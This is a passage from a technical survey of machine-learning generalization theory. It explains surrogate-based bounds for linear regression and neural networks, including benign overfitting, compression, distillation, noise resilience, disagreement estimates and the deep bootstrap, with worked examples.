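for every algorithm, every distribution and any number of coordinates. In the best-known hard cases for this loss, the ordinary information bound does not fall with n at all. Reducing the weights to a single number is enough. The reason is that the gap is a linear function of the weights here. A suitable random projection leaves w unchanged on average, so the average gap also stays the same, although each projected copy differs greatly from w. Meanwhile one noisy number can reveal very little about the training set.

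The convex problem with a million coordinates of ±0.001 has this form, with L = 1/2 and R = 1. For its 10,000 examples, the surrogate lowers the information bound from 1.18 to 0.04. That is still looser than the stability bound of 0.005, and the true gap is 0.0025. Sefidgaran and colleagues also extend the method to some non-convex problems that depend on the weights only through such products, where the bound falls more slowly, as n^(−1/4).

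Other researchers had proved that, for some convex problems, every accurate learner must let an observer identify a large share of its training examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues show that each such learner has a surrogate with nearly the same generalization gap, from which no observer can identify a large share of the examples. They conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. That holds only if "good generalization" means a small gap, and a predictor that ignores its data also has no gap. The surrogate's weight vector can be far longer than the problem allows, so the surrogate does not satisfy the conditions of the earlier theorem, and the result does not guarantee that it predicts as well as the original learner.

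## The surrogate method in overparameterized linear regression

For linear regression with more features than examples, Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by removing the noise from the training labels. Earlier work had established when the learned predictor does well in this setting, so we can see how much of the result comes from uniform convergence.

### Reversing the label noise

Each input x has d features, with d > n, and the labels are y = w*·x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise of variance σ². The loss is the squared error, so no predictor has risk below σ². Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, and let y and ξ now also stand for the vectors of training labels and noise. The learned predictor is the least-norm interpolant

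ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

It has no training error, and in favourable problems its risk tends to σ², so its generalization gap also tends to σ².

Negrea and colleagues prove that two-sided uniform convergence cannot show that the risk tends to σ², which would require the bound to fall to σ². They consider any sequence of classes, fixed before seeing the data, that contain the learned predictor with probability above 2/3. Even if overfitting is benign, the average of the largest absolute gap in the class reaches or nearly reaches 2σ² at arbitrarily large n.

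The proof is like the one for junk features, except that it flips the sign of the label noise instead of the junk part of the inputs, so w*·x + ξ becomes w*·x − ξ. The gap is again about 4σ² − σ² = 3σ². It occurs at least two-thirds of the time, which gives the average of 2σ².

Bartlett and Long point out that this failure is again two-sided, so their objection to Nagarajan and Kolter's example applies here too. If we keep only the predictors that the algorithm typically returns, the largest one-sided gap is about σ², which is the value we want, but only because those predictors all have low risk already.

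### A fit to the same inputs without the noise

The surrogate w̃ is the least-norm predictor that fits the noiseless labels w*·x at the same training inputs. It equals Pw*, where P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects a weight vector onto the span of the training inputs. Because ŵ is a linear function of the labels, it splits into two pieces:

ŵ = w̃ + u, where u = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ.

The vector u holds everything the learned predictor memorized from the noise. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the three parts of the general surrogate decomposition become:

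| Part | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, L_D(ŵ) − L_D(w̃) | uᵀΣu, on average over the noise | Harm that the memorized noise does on new inputs |
| Surrogate's gap, L_D(w̃) − L_S(w̃) | σ² − ‖ξ‖²/n + (w* − w̃)ᵀΣ(w* − w̃) | Luck in the noise, plus signal that the training inputs missed |
| Empirical difference, L_S(w̃) − L_S(ŵ) | ‖ξ‖²/n | Noise that the surrogate leaves unfitted |

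Negrea and colleagues use uniform convergence only to bound the surrogate's gap, and their bound covers the surrogates for every possible set of training inputs. It accounts for three kinds of fluctuation: the average squared noise may differ from σ², the noise may happen to correlate with a surrogate's errors, and the sample covariance may differ from Σ.

The risk difference needs a separate argument, which they take from Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*.

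### Effective ranks and benign covariances

That argument depends on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of Σ, which are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. It uses two effective ranks for the directions after the k-th:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1},  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both equal N if N equal eigenvalues remain, and both are smaller if a few large ones dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b > 1 is a constant that the theorem does not specify. This divides the directions into k* strong ones and a tail of weak ones. A sequence of covariances is benign if

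r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero.

The term σ²k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy examples. The other noise term, σ²n/R_{k*}, is the error from using the tail to fit noise. The tail plays the same role as the junk features, so the interpolant fits the noise ξᵢ by adding ξᵢ/T times the tail part of xᵢ to its weights, where T is the sum of the tail eigenvalues. This shifts the prediction on a new input by ξᵢ/T times the inner product of the tail parts of xᵢ and the new input, which has variance Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ². Over n examples the variances of these shifts add up to σ²n Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ²/T², which equals σ²n/R_{k*}.

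Bartlett, Long and colleagues prove that these two terms give the noise's contribution to the excess risk up to constant factors. If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, the average excess risk stays above a constant multiple of σ². The condition on r₀ comes from the signal, and its sufficient and necessary versions differ by a logarithmic factor. Their lower bound requires only that r₀/(n ln(1 + r₀)) tend to zero, and *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) still lists this difference. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) summarizes the theorem as an "if and only if", which is accurate for the noise but not quite for the signal.

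The conditions are hard to meet when the covariance is fixed and has infinitely many directions. Eigenvalues that fall as k^(−1.1) have r_k ≈ 10k, so k* is about bn/10 and k*/n does not approach zero as n grows. In the family k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. The conditions are much easier to meet when the dimension d is finite and grows with n. Even if the main eigenvalues fall exponentially, overfitting is benign when we add the same small variance to each of the d directions, provided d grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

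### One strong feature and 999,999 weak ones

Putting the pieces together gives the bound of Negrea and colleagues. For unspecified constants C and c, the average risk of the learned predictor is at most

σ² + C[ σ²/√n + σ‖w*‖√(λ₁r₀/n) + ‖w*‖²λ₁ max(√(r₀/n), r₀/n) ] + cσ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Suppose n = 10,000, and Σ has one eigenvalue of 1 and 999,999 equal ones that add up to 1. Let σ² = 1, and let w* be 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the others. Then r₀ = 2, while r₁ and R₁ are both 999,999. If b is below about 100, k* = 1. Without the unspecified constants, the terms are:

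| Term | Part of the decomposition | Size |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Empirical difference | 1 |
| Chance variation in the average noise, σ²√(2/n) | Surrogate's gap | 0.014 |
| Correlation between noise and surrogate errors | Surrogate's gap | 0.014 |
| Error in the sample covariance | Surrogate's gap | 0.014 |
| σ²k*/n | Risk difference | 0.0001 |
| σ²n/R_{k*} | Risk difference | 0.010 |

The total is 1.05, and a direct calculation for Gaussian inputs gives a true risk of about 1.010. Nearly all of the true excess comes from the noise in the weak features.

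Now reduce the number of features towards n, keeping the sum of the small eigenvalues at 1. The terms for the surrogate's gap do not change, because r₀ stays at 2. Only n/R_{k*} grows:

| Features | n/R₁ | True excess risk, about n/(d − n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 11,000 | 0.91 | 10 |

With 11,000 features, the weak parts of the inputs are no longer close to perpendicular, so fitting the noise requires much larger weights than one would expect from n/R₁. The condition on k* excludes this case. With fewer than about bn features, no k satisfies r_k ≥ bn, so the lower bound on the excess risk applies instead of the upper bound.

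Uniform convergence over the surrogates would give the same small number whether the learned predictor were nearly perfect or useless, because the surrogates contain none of the memorized noise. Any harm from overfitting appears only in the risk difference, which Negrea and colleagues control by citing the direct analysis. They acknowledge that the empirical difference does not vanish either, but tends to σ² because the surrogate leaves all of the noise unfitted. This does not weaken the bound, since σ² is the risk we expect, but it means that the learned predictor and its surrogate remain different on the training data.

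The surrogate's gap, the part that uniform convergence does cover, is also easy here, averaging about 10⁻⁸ compared with 0.042 from the three terms in the table. The chance variation in the average noise also appears with the opposite sign in the empirical difference, so it cancels unless we bound the two separately.

The direct analysis, which has no surrogate, also uses uniform convergence for this part. The missed signal w* − w̃ is perpendicular to every training input, so its variance under the sample covariance is zero. Its true variance is therefore at most ‖w*‖² times the supremum, over all directions, of the sample covariance's error. Negrea and colleagues note that their decomposition separates the same terms as the earlier proof but follows from a choice of surrogate instead of a calculation specific to regression.

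### The error that Tsigler found

An earlier version of the paper claimed to bound the largest gap among the surrogates by a constant times (σ² + w*ᵀΣw*)/√n, without r₀. It concluded that the risk tends to σ² under weaker conditions than those of Bartlett, Long and colleagues. Alexander Tsigler, a coauthor of the 2019 analysis, found an error in this argument.

A small change to the worked example shows that the claim was false. Suppose the small eigenvalues add up to n/4 instead of 1, and the number of features grows much faster than n. Then w*ᵀΣw* and k* are still 1 and n/R₁ still tends to zero, so the earlier bound tends to σ². But the weak features are now strong enough together that the shortest interpolant puts a weight of only n/(n + n/4) = 0.8 on the strong feature. It fits the rest of the signal with weak features, which do not help on new inputs, so its risk tends to σ² + 0.04,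 above the bound.

The surrogate class fails as well. It contains predictors fitted to other inputs, and some happen to suit the weak features of the actual sample. One such predictor has a weight of 0.5 on the strong feature and uses the weak ones to halve its remaining error on the training examples. Its excess risk is 0.25, but measured on the sample it is only about 0.06. w*ᵀΣw* is too small to limit this effect because it measures variance only along w*, and the surrogates can point in other directions.

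The corrected bound restores r₀, which is about n/4 in this example, so the example is ruled out. When ‖w*‖²λ₁ is bounded, the sufficient conditions are again the benign ones. The surrogate method therefore reinterprets the theorem but does not extend it.

A better treatment of the signal came from Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*. If w*ᵢ is the true weight in the i-th direction, they bound the signal's contribution to the excess risk by a constant times

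(T/n)² Σ_{i≤k} w*ᵢ²/λᵢ + Σ_{i>k} λᵢw*ᵢ².

In the original example this is (1/10,000)² = 10⁻⁸, which matches the direct calculation. When T = n/4 it is 0.06, close to the true 0.04. The paper also proves matching lower bounds under slightly stronger assumptions, so for the signal, this result is much more precise than the uniform argument.

### A simple part and a spiky part

In the survey *Deep learning*, Bartlett and colleagues divide an interpolating predictor differently, into a simple component that predicts well and a spiky component that fits the noise without doing much harm. Their simplest example is kernel smoothing, which predicts an average of the training labels, weighted toward nearby examples. If the weight becomes infinite at distance zero, the prediction at each training input must equal its label. Away from the training inputs, where the predictor has narrow spikes, the prediction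 is still an ordinary local average. For suitable weights and averaging width, this interpolating rule learns smooth functions at the best possible rate, even from noisy labels.

In regression, the simple component uses the k* strong directions and the spiky component uses the tail. The tail also acts as a regularizer. Since the tail parts of the inputs are nearly perpendicular and of similar length, the strong weights are close to those of ridge regression, which minimizes

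‖X_strong w − y‖² + T‖w‖².

Bartlett and colleagues call this self-induced regularization, because the penalty T comes from the data instead of being chosen. *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* (2022) bases its proof on this ridge description instead of the usual separation of signal and noise. The penalty can be too large, as in the example with T = n/4. Tsigler and Bartlett show that adding a negative explicit penalty can then help, if there are few strong directions and the signal is strong compared with the noise.

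The surrogate separates signal from noise, whereas the simple component separates strong directions from weak ones. In the worked example with a million features, the contributions to the excess risk are roughly:

| | From the signal | From the memorized noise |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Weak features | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻² |

The surrogate covers the left column and the simple component covers the top row. Either way, we must still calculate the largest entry, the noise in the weak features, directly. But uniform convergence applies more naturally to the simple component. It belongs to a class with k* parameters, here just one, so 10,000 examples are plenty, and we can describe that class without knowing w*. We could use the simple component as the surrogate instead, and the risk difference would again be about 0.01 and the empirical difference about σ².

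Removing the noise works neatly because the Euclidean least-norm interpolant is linear in the labels, so it equals the noiseless fit plus the memorized noise. Least-norm interpolants for other norms are generally not linear in the labels. The Gaussian-width bounds of Koehler and colleagues do not require this linearity, but they assume Gaussian inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that for the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute weights, whether overfitting is benign can depend heavily on whether the data are Gaussian.

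## Surrogates for trained neural networks

In linear regression we can write down exactly what the label noise contributes to the weights, and subtracting that contribution gives a surrogate. Nobody can do this for a network trained on photographs, so the surrogate has to be something we can build, such as a compressed, distilled or noisy copy of the network. We then need a second argument to connect the surrogate to the original network, which several well-known results lack.

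### Adding the disagreement to the surrogate's error

Let g be any surrogate for a trained classifier h_S. If h_S mislabels an input, then either g makes the same mistake or the two classifiers disagree. Therefore

L_D(h_S) ≤ L_D(g) + P(h_S(x) ≠ g(x)).

The last term does not involve the correct labels, so we can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Suppose we set aside 10,000 of them until both classifiers are trained, and then find that the classifiers disagree on 2%. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence the true disagreement rate is at most 2% + √(ln 20 / 20,000), or 3.2%. (An exact binomial calculation reduces the added uncertainty from 1.2 points to about 0.25.) If another argument shows that g has a risk of at most 5%, the risk of h_S is at most 8.2%. As with a test set, the number of weights in h_S makes no difference. Comparing 100 surrogates and keeping the best raises the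 uncertainty only to 1.9 points.

The inequality counts every disagreement as a mistake by h_S. If h_S has a risk of 5% and g a risk of 8%, they disagree on at least 3% of inputs and the bound is at least 11%. A useful surrogate must therefore be nearly as accurate as the original and simple enough to certify. *Bound to Disagree*, by Bazinet and colleagues, uses disagreement in this way.

### What compression proves

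Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, look for a surrogate g that has few free weights but gives nearly the same outputs as the trained network on the training data. If g has q free weights with r possible values each, there are only r^q candidates, and the finite-class argument applies. When the outputs are close enough, g is right on every training example that h_S classifies with a margin above γ. With high probability,

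L_D(g) ≤ L_S^γ(h_S) + C √(q ln r / n),

where L_S^γ is the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ. With 50,000 examples and 8 bits per weight, the finite-class formula keeps the penalty below 10 percentage points only if g has fewer than about 180 free weights.

The left side is the risk of g. The two networks need to agree only on the training inputs, so h_S could still behave differently on new ones. Certificates for compressed language models have the same limitation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge it, but they note as an advantage that the argument needs no hypothesis class containing h_S.

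Their compression relies on noise stability. When they added noise to one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the later layers quickly damped it. To compress a layer with weight matrix A, they draw k random matrices M₁, …, M_k with entries ±1 before seeing the data, and store only the inner product of A with each one. To approximate A, they multiply each random matrix by its inner product and average the results. This average equals A plus an error that behaves like random noise, which the later layers damp.

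The number k depends on the layer cushion, the smallest value over the training inputs of

‖A·input‖ / (‖A‖_F · ‖input‖),

where ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For random weights and 1,000 units the cushion is about 0.03. Training raises it, especially in the later layers, because real inputs line up with the directions that the layer amplifies most. In a smaller network, AlexNet, training on random labels produced lower cushions than training on true labels.

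VGG-19 had a validation error of 7.55%. For some of its layers, Arora and colleagues report an effective number of weights, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for depth:

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
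| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

The later layers compress to 1–3% of their size, but the method makes layers 4 and 6 larger. Even if we use the smaller number in each row, these seven layers have about 830,000 effective weights. Dividing that by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 4, so the bound is vacuous for the compressed network as well. It is still far smaller than the earlier norm-based bounds, the best of which was about 10¹⁵ for this network.

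### From the compressed network back to the original

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, proved a bound for the original network. They write its generalization gap as the surrogate's gap plus

[L_D(h_S) − L_D(g)] − [L_S(h_S) − L_S(g)].

This combines the risk difference and the empirical difference from the general decomposition. If the losses of h_S and g typically differ by r, averaging over n examples estimates that difference to within about r/√n. With r = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the amount that compression adds to the bound falls from 0.1 to about 0.001, which is why Suzuki and colleagues can claim a better rate for the original network than for the compressed one.

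That estimate would be enough for a pair of networks chosen in advance. Because training chooses the pair, the proof uses a local Rademacher complexity, which covers all pairs of networks whose outputs are close on average. The resulting bound can be much tighter when the singular values of each weight matrix fall quickly. For ten layers of 1,000 units and 50,000 examples, the main factor drops from about 45 in a bound based on the number of weights to 1.4 in one based on the number of units. Both figures omit logarithmic factors, and the second also omits a factor that can grow with depth.

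However, the pairs come from classes fixed before anyone sees the data, and Rademacher complexity limits differences in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem therefore applies to this argument, which can't give a useful bound in their linear example.

In *Compression Implies Generalization*, Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) connect the original predictor to the compressed one by making the compression work on new inputs too. They choose the compression's random numbers independently of the sample and require that, for any given input, the compressed predictor's output is close to the original's with probability at least 1 − 1/n.

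Suppose, for example, that a classifier takes a weighted average of a million simple classifiers, each of which outputs a number between −1 and 1. We draw 1,981 of them with probabilities equal to their weights and take the plain average. By Hoeffding's inequality, on any given input this average is within 0.1 of the original output with probability at least 99.99%, whether or not the input was in the training sample. A generalization bound for the sampled average therefore also applies to the original classifier, with a small loss of margin.

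For neural networks, closeness also depends on properties such as how much the activations shrink a layer's output. Grønlund and colleagues include these properties in the framework and use it to extend the earlier compression bounds to the original network. For linear classifiers, their method gives a bound of order (R²/γ²) ln n / n when every training margin is at least γ. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, R²/γ² is about 0.9n, so with 1,000 examples the bound is about 6, ignoring constant factors.

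### Distillation into a simpler network

Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, obtain the surrogate by training a network g to imitate the original while penalizing its complexity. Let p_h(x) and p_g(x) be the probabilities that the two networks assign to the possible labels. When h_S makes a mistake, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so

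L_D(h_S) ≤ 2 E‖p_h(x) − p_g(x)‖₁ + 2 E[1 − p_g(x)_y].

If the average distance is 0.01 and g gives the correct label an average probability of 0.98, the bound is 6%. The first term is a smooth version of disagreement and can be estimated from inputs without labels. The second term depends only on the simpler network, so uniform convergence over simple networks can control it.

Their theorem covers every original network in a large class, so its bound still contains that class's Rademacher complexity. But this complexity is measured on m extra inputs, which can be unlabelled data or artificial variations of the training inputs. It shrinks as m grows, so computation can replace labelled data. However, a norm-based estimate that starts near 10¹⁵ and falls as 1/√m would need about 10³² times as many inputs to reach 0.1. An estimate based on counting weights would need far fewer. Setting aside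 unlabelled inputs until both networks are trained removes the complexity term, because Hoeffding's inequality then applies to that one pair of networks.

Artificial inputs must also cover the places where real inputs occur. Hsu and colleagues prove that a mixture of uniformly random points and training inputs with added Gaussian noise does this if the real inputs have a sufficiently smooth density. The noise has standard deviation n^(−1/(2α+d)), where n is the number of training inputs, d is the number of coordinates and α ≤ 1 measures the smoothness. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is more than 0.99. Noise that large would hide the pictures, so the guarantee is of little use in so many dimensions.

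In the experiments, the original network was an eight-layer residual network with a test error of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.8% on MNIST. Standard bounds were about 10¹⁵. Distillation lowered them by a factor of nearly 10¹⁰ with hardly any change in training or test error, but they were still about 10⁵.

How the bounds change is more informative than how large they are. Hsu and colleagues trained six-layer networks with 64, 256 and 1,024 units per layer on MNIST. The margins, divided by the complexity estimate, differed greatly between widths before distillation and were nearly the same afterwards. Randomizing a quarter of the labels made these normalized margins much smaller. A separate proof that applied uniform convergence directly to the original network gave a bound that still depended on width and fell only as n^(−1/4).

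*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) works in the opposite direction, bounding the small network's expected generalization gap using the gap of the large network that taught it and the divergence between the two learning processes. This helps if we already understand why the large network generalizes, but that is what we are trying to explain.

### Removing the noise from a noise-tolerant network

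PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to a network with random noise in its weights. To transfer such a bound to the network without noise, we need to know that the noise rarely changes predictions on new inputs, but we can only check this on the training inputs. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows how to infer resilience to noise on new inputs from resilience on the training inputs.

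For ReLU networks, their conditions limit the size of each layer's output and of the layer Jacobians. They also require the input to each hidden unit to stay away from zero, so that noise does not switch the unit on or off. The proof takes the conditions in order, from the lower layers up. Once the earlier conditions hold on nearly all new inputs, noise can barely change the quantities in the next one. A PAC-Bayes bound on how often the noisy network violates that condition then also applies, with a small loss, to the network without noise. The last step does the same for the classification margin. The result is roughly

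L_D(h_S) ≤ L_S^γ(h_S) + D · ‖W − Z‖ / (σ√n),

where D is the depth, W and Z are the trained and initial weights, and σ is the largest noise level that the conditions allow.

This avoids the product of spectral norms. On MNIST, with 40 units per layer, the new bound grew with depth as 1.57^D and the older ones as 2.15^D, so twenty extra layers multiply the new bound by about 8,000 and the older ones by about 4.5 million. But the new bound was orders of magnitude larger in shallower networks and became the smallest only at a depth of 28. It was this large because of the condition on hidden units, under which the unit closest to switching limits σ. Nagarajan and Kolter calculated that ignoring half of the units in each layer would reduce the limiting factor to about 100, but the theorem does not allow this.

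Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, use a related bound for networks that start from a hand-designed image-processing algorithm. It covers every network within distance R of the starting weights, if changing the weights by up to τ barely affects the outputs. The bound on the gap is

4 √( (R² h ln(4dh)/τ² + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ),

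where d is the number of weight matrices and h is their largest dimension. Even with R = τ, h = 100 and d = 5, bringing this below 0.1 takes more than 1.2 million examples. They offer the bound as a reason to keep the weights near their starting values, and not as a numerical certificate. In their tests on four image datasets, networks that moved less tended to have smaller gaps.

### Deleting the noisy weights

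Nagarajan and Kolter mention their noise-tolerance method when they discuss deleting the noise weights from their linear classifier. The classifier that remains has a good bound. Their theorem rules out using two-sided uniform convergence to extend that bound to the original classifier, but it does not rule out measuring the difference in risk between the two.

If there are 1,000 training examples and the signal has two coordinates, storing each signal weight in 8 bits places the surrogate in a class of 2¹⁶ classifiers. The surrogate makes no training errors, so with 95% confidence its risk is at most (16 ln 2 + ln 20)/1,000, or 1.4%. This assumes we know in advance which two of the million or so coordinates carry the signal. If we choose them after seeing the data, the union bound must cover every possible pair, which raises the bound to 4.1%.

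The original classifier disagrees with the surrogate on about 4 new inputs in 100,000. In a sample of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, we would usually see no disagreement, which limits the true disagreement rate to 0.03% with 95% confidence. The original's risk is therefore at most about 4.1%, with 90% confidence for both steps together. This bound is useful even though every two-sided uniform bound for the same classifier is nearly vacuous.

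The two classifiers still disagree on every example in the noise-reversed sample S′. But the unlabelled inputs are drawn after training, so they have to be representative only for this pair, not for every classifier that training might return. Unrepresentative samples are very rare for a single pair, and we can include them in the 5% chance of failure.

This argument needs unlabelled inputs from outside the training set, because h_S depends on the training inputs. A network that memorized random labels could agree with its surrogate on every training input but on few others. Comparing real-valued outputs on the training data would instead make the surrogate look much worse than it is, because deleting the noise weights changes a training example's score by about 32 but a new example's by only about 1.

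Measuring the disagreement between the original classifier and its surrogate certifies the original but doesn't explain why the two agree. In the linear example, they agree because the noise weights are nearly perpendicular to a new input. For deep networks, a bound on the surrogate would explain part of the generalization, but the agreement would need to be explained separately.

### Two networks trained on the same data

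The surrogate inequality requires a certified surrogate. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that the error can often be estimated without one. Two networks trained on the same data disagreed on unlabelled inputs nearly as often as each was wrong. Nagarajan included this method in the last part of his thesis as an alternative to complexity-based bounds.

Calibration explains why the disagreement rate between networks can equal their error rate. Suppose that, on each input in some group, 80% of trained networks choose label A and the rest choose B. Two random networks then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the networks are calibrated, A is correct on 80% of these inputs, and a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If A is correct on only 60% of them, the error rate rises to 44% but the disagreement rate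 stays at 32%.

Unlabelled data cannot distinguish these cases. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels.

Disagreement between two training runs can badly underestimate test error, as it does for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. Training starts from zero weights and adds up the examples, so shuffling them does not change the final weights. Two runs would therefore always agree, even if the labels were coin flips and both runs were wrong half the time.

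### Fresh data instead of repeated data

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compare a network with one that has the same architecture and training settings but receives new examples at every step. The second network can serve as a surrogate whose error is easy to estimate, because each new batch is test data until the network trains on it. The original network's risk equals the surrogate's risk plus the difference between the two risks, which they call the bootstrap error.

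Measuring this difference takes far more data than CIFAR-10 contains. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore generated 6 million similar images with a diffusion model and labelled them with an accurate classifier. One network made 100 passes through 50,000 images, while the other made one pass through 5 million. They stopped both if the first network's training error fell to 1%, since after that the first network would hardly change while the second would keep improving. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the two test errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other.

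These are soft errors, meaning one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When labels are noisy, two networks can have the same soft error but different ordinary errors. Suppose a random 10% of labels are wrong. With unlimited fresh data, a network can learn to give the more common label a probability of 90%, which results in a soft error of 18% and an ordinary error of 10%. A network that fits every noisy label may behave on new inputs as if it drew labels at random in the same 90:10 proportion, in which case both errors are 18%.

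The comparison suggests a different explanation for why some architectures generalize better, which is that they learn faster. A convolutional network and a fully connected one can both fit 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network does much better on new images. It also learns faster from fresh data, where memorizing the sample is not an issue. If the bootstrap error is small for both networks, we can explain why the convolutional network generalizes better by explaining why it learns faster.

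Nakkiran and colleagues do not prove that the bootstrap error is small. They note that stability bounds cannot limit it tightly, because the generalization gap can be large even when the two networks have nearly the same risk. A proof would have to compare training on repeated examples with training on fresh ones. They suggest that the statistical theory of the bootstrap, which studies resampling from a finite sample, might eventually provide such a proof.
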